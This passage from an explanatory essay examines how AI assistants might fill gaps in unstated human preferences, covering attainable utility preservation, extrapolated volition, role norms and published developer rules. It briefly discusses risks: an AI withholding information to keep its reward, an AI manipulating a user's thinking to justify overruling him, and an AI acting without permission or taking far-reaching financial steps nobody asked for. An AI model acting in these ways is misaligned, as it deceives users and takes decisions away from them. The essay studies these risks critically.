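*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, is more optimistic about contracts that people have written. It compares a contract to a radio signal that repeats enough for a listener to rebuild what was lost, and finds language models superb at this. But the method can't fill every gap, because a listener can rebuild only a message that somebody sent, and Ruth and Tom never sent one about privacy.

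A judge is also independent of both parties, whereas an AI that fills gaps in its own instructions is judging its own work. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that AI agents in online commerce should take on the duties of loyalty and disclosure that the law already expects of people who act for others. A duty of disclosure would require Ruth's AI to tell her that it had filled a gap and how. That duty would matter more with a very capable AI, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that such an AI might withhold information to keep its current reward.

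### Keeping options open

If an AI can't tell which way people will decide, it could at least leave them able to decide either way. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed one way of doing this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the AI some extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them. In a simplified form:

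reward = task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the AI could do on extra goal *i* from then on, and λ sets how cautious it should be.

Suppose the AI has to bring Tom's spending records into Ruth's app. It can merge his records with hers and delete the originals, or it can link the two sets and keep both. Merging is worth 10 as a piece of work, and linking is worth 8 because it is clumsier. The table gives invented values for three extra goals.

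| Extra goal | If it does nothing | If it merges the records | If it links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show all purchases to both | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Keep some purchases private | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Go back to separate records | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average change | 0 | 4 | 0.33 |

With λ set to 1, merging scores 10 − 4 = 6 and linking scores 8 − 0.33 = 7.67, so the AI links the records and the couple can still change their minds. With λ set to 0.5, merging would score 8 and linking 7.83, so merging would win. By choosing λ, the developer therefore decides how much convenience to give up to protect a preference that nobody has yet.

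The formula penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages an AI from gathering power it doesn't need. Merging, for example, adds to the penalty because it makes it easier to show all purchases. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that even randomly chosen extra goals were enough to prevent some kinds of irreversible damage.

This method protects the AI's options, which may differ from Ruth's. Other researchers reward the AI for increasing people's control over what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an assistant that suggests code. The assistant completes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. It has to recognize that the choice is open, but it doesn't need to know what the programmer wants. In a study of 18 people, participants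 preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time.

But doing nothing also closes options. The penalty compares each action with inaction, so the AI isn't penalized for letting a deadline pass. If the brother's assistant keeps six versions of the speech open until the morning of the wedding, he won't have time to learn any of them. If Ruth and Tom have until Friday to accept a cheaper mortgage, an AI that waits past Friday for them to form a view makes the decision for them by letting the offer lapse.

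Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. Letting Ruth see every payment increases what she can do but reduces what Tom can keep private, and no formula that adds up options can determine how to weigh the two. Keeping options open seems most useful over short periods, when the AI knows roughly when the people will decide and what they will lose by waiting.

### What people would want after reflection

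A more ambitious proposal is for the AI to work out what people would eventually decide. In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should aim for humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Barnett reads it as an aspiration for when researchers have solved the rest of the alignment problem, not as a minimum for survival.

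The same idea can apply to one person. It works well for Tom, who would choose the curry if he knew how often it arrived hot. It would also help the brother with choices he makes badly because he is tired or upset.

His father is a harder case, because his decision may depend on what he learns first. If he talks to his mother first and learns that any mention would be painful for her, he might leave his father out and come to think that the day belongs to his sister. If he rereads his father's old letters first, he might mention him and come to think that silence would be a kind of betrayal. Either way, he could be calm and well informed and never regret his choice. In the auctions run by Ariely and colleagues, groups settled on different prices for the same noise. That is weak evidence about where years of reflection would lead, but nobody has shown that reflection always leads to the same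 place.

The word "coherent" is meant to address this, because the AI would act only where the possible results of reflection agree. That limit is sensible, but it gives the AI no guidance about the father.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues distinguish preferences that become better informed from preferences that simply change. Someone who learns that the curry is usually hot has a better-informed preference. Someone whose values drift, or who takes up a new way of life, has different preferences but not better-informed ones. Thinking harder can produce the results of learning sooner, but it can't show which of two ways of life to take up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also find it far from clear how to put a standard like extrapolated volition into practice.

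People would also have trouble checking it. An AI that overrules the brother could claim that he would have agreed after enough thought, and he could not disprove this. The AI might even influence his thinking so that the claim came true.

### Doing the job of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI with norms suited to its role, rather than with anyone's preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does.

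Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When people rate chatbot answers, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they want it for themselves. The researchers accept rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh price against quality. Tom's Friday dinner would qualify. They object to using one reward for everything a person cares about over many years.

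By their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. It recognises that some options are hard to compare, and helps the person make an informed choice instead of pretending to know which is better. It lets people's values grow and change without manipulating them, and it respects the interests of others.

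These norms specify how the AI should act when there is no preference to satisfy, which is a difficult case for the other proposals. Financial advisers often meet couples who have never discussed whether to share an account. A good adviser explains both arrangements, sets up something the couple can easily change, and asks again in six months, rather than predicting which arrangement will earn her the best review. If the AI did the same for Ruth and Tom, it would be doing its job properly even though neither could say what they wanted.

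Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms, with different norms for different kinds of AI, because they think it unrealistic and dangerous to expect one system to serve humanity's combined preferences. They concede that many existing social norms are oppressive. Negotiation will probably also produce general statements, such as "respect people's autonomy", that don't settle whether the first month in Ruth's app should be open or private. The norms would then be another incomplete contract, with gaps the AI would still have to fill.

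Norms also don't solve the problem of motivation. An AI might understand perfectly what a good assistant would do and not act on it, just as it might with human values. But people can check whether an assistant explained both accounts and asked again six months later, which they can't do for its prediction of what they would want after years of thought.

### The rules that developers write

Anthropic already publishes rules of this kind in its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026. Under these rules, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and any standards the person would take for granted, such as staying in the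 programming language they are already using. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, takes a similar approach. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI asks its models to find the most plausible reading of a request and usually attempt it, stating any assumptions, instead of asking first. They should ask when the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and user to agree on what the model may do alone, and it wants models to prefer methods that have few side effects and that people can easily reverse.

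Both sets of rules work well for unstated preferences, because the most plausible reading of a request is often right. Stating assumptions also helps with tacit preferences, since the brother can react to a draft and a note on the tone the model assumed. For the question about his father, no reading is correct, so the useful instructions are to state assumptions and keep work reversible. That way he learns that there is a choice and can change it. The model still has to identify this assumption as more important than the dozens of others in the speech.

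### What changes as AI becomes more capable

Suppose Ruth asks a far more capable AI to "sort out our money". It could close accounts, change the mortgage, move both pensions and sell the flat that Tom owned before they met. Each step might be reasonable on its own, but together they would settle how far Ruth and Tom merge their lives, which they have never discussed.

Greater ability also weakens some of the safeguards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with a strong incentive to let people decide gives up more value when it has more actions to choose from. A developer who wants a useful product will therefore be under more pressure to let the AI act alone. A more capable AI will also often know things that its users don't, which in the file-deletion example was enough to make acting without permission the better plan.

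A more capable AI will probably also work for longer before anyone checks on it. Over a month, it may base hundreds of decisions on an assumption it made on the first morning. By the end of the month, other people may depend on the result, such as the bank that approved the new mortgage and the family that moved into Tom's flat.

The cost of reversing a decision can change what the AI should do. Suppose Ruth and Tom would find out from a trial whether they want to combine their finances, and there is a 60% chance that they do. The arrangement that suits them is worth 10, the other is worth nothing, and the trial costs them 1 in time and trouble. Trying first is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. The AI could instead combine everything now and undo it if they are unhappy, at a cost of *c*:

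value of acting now = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − *c*) = 10 − 0.4*c*

Acting now is better as long as *c* is below 2.5. For a setting in an app, *c* might be 0.5, so the AI should pick a default and tell them. For the sale of the flat, *c* could be more than the 10 they would gain by undoing the decision. They would then be left with whatever the AI chose, and acting now would be worth only 6. The AI should arrange a trial that leaves the flat unsold, perhaps by letting it for six months and paying the rent into a joint account.

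This calculation assumes that a trial reveals what the couple want and doesn't shape it, which may not be true. It also requires the AI to estimate *c* correctly, including effects on people that can't be undone. Ruth can turn off the shared list of purchases in a second, but if she has seen the payment to the jeweller, she will still know about it.
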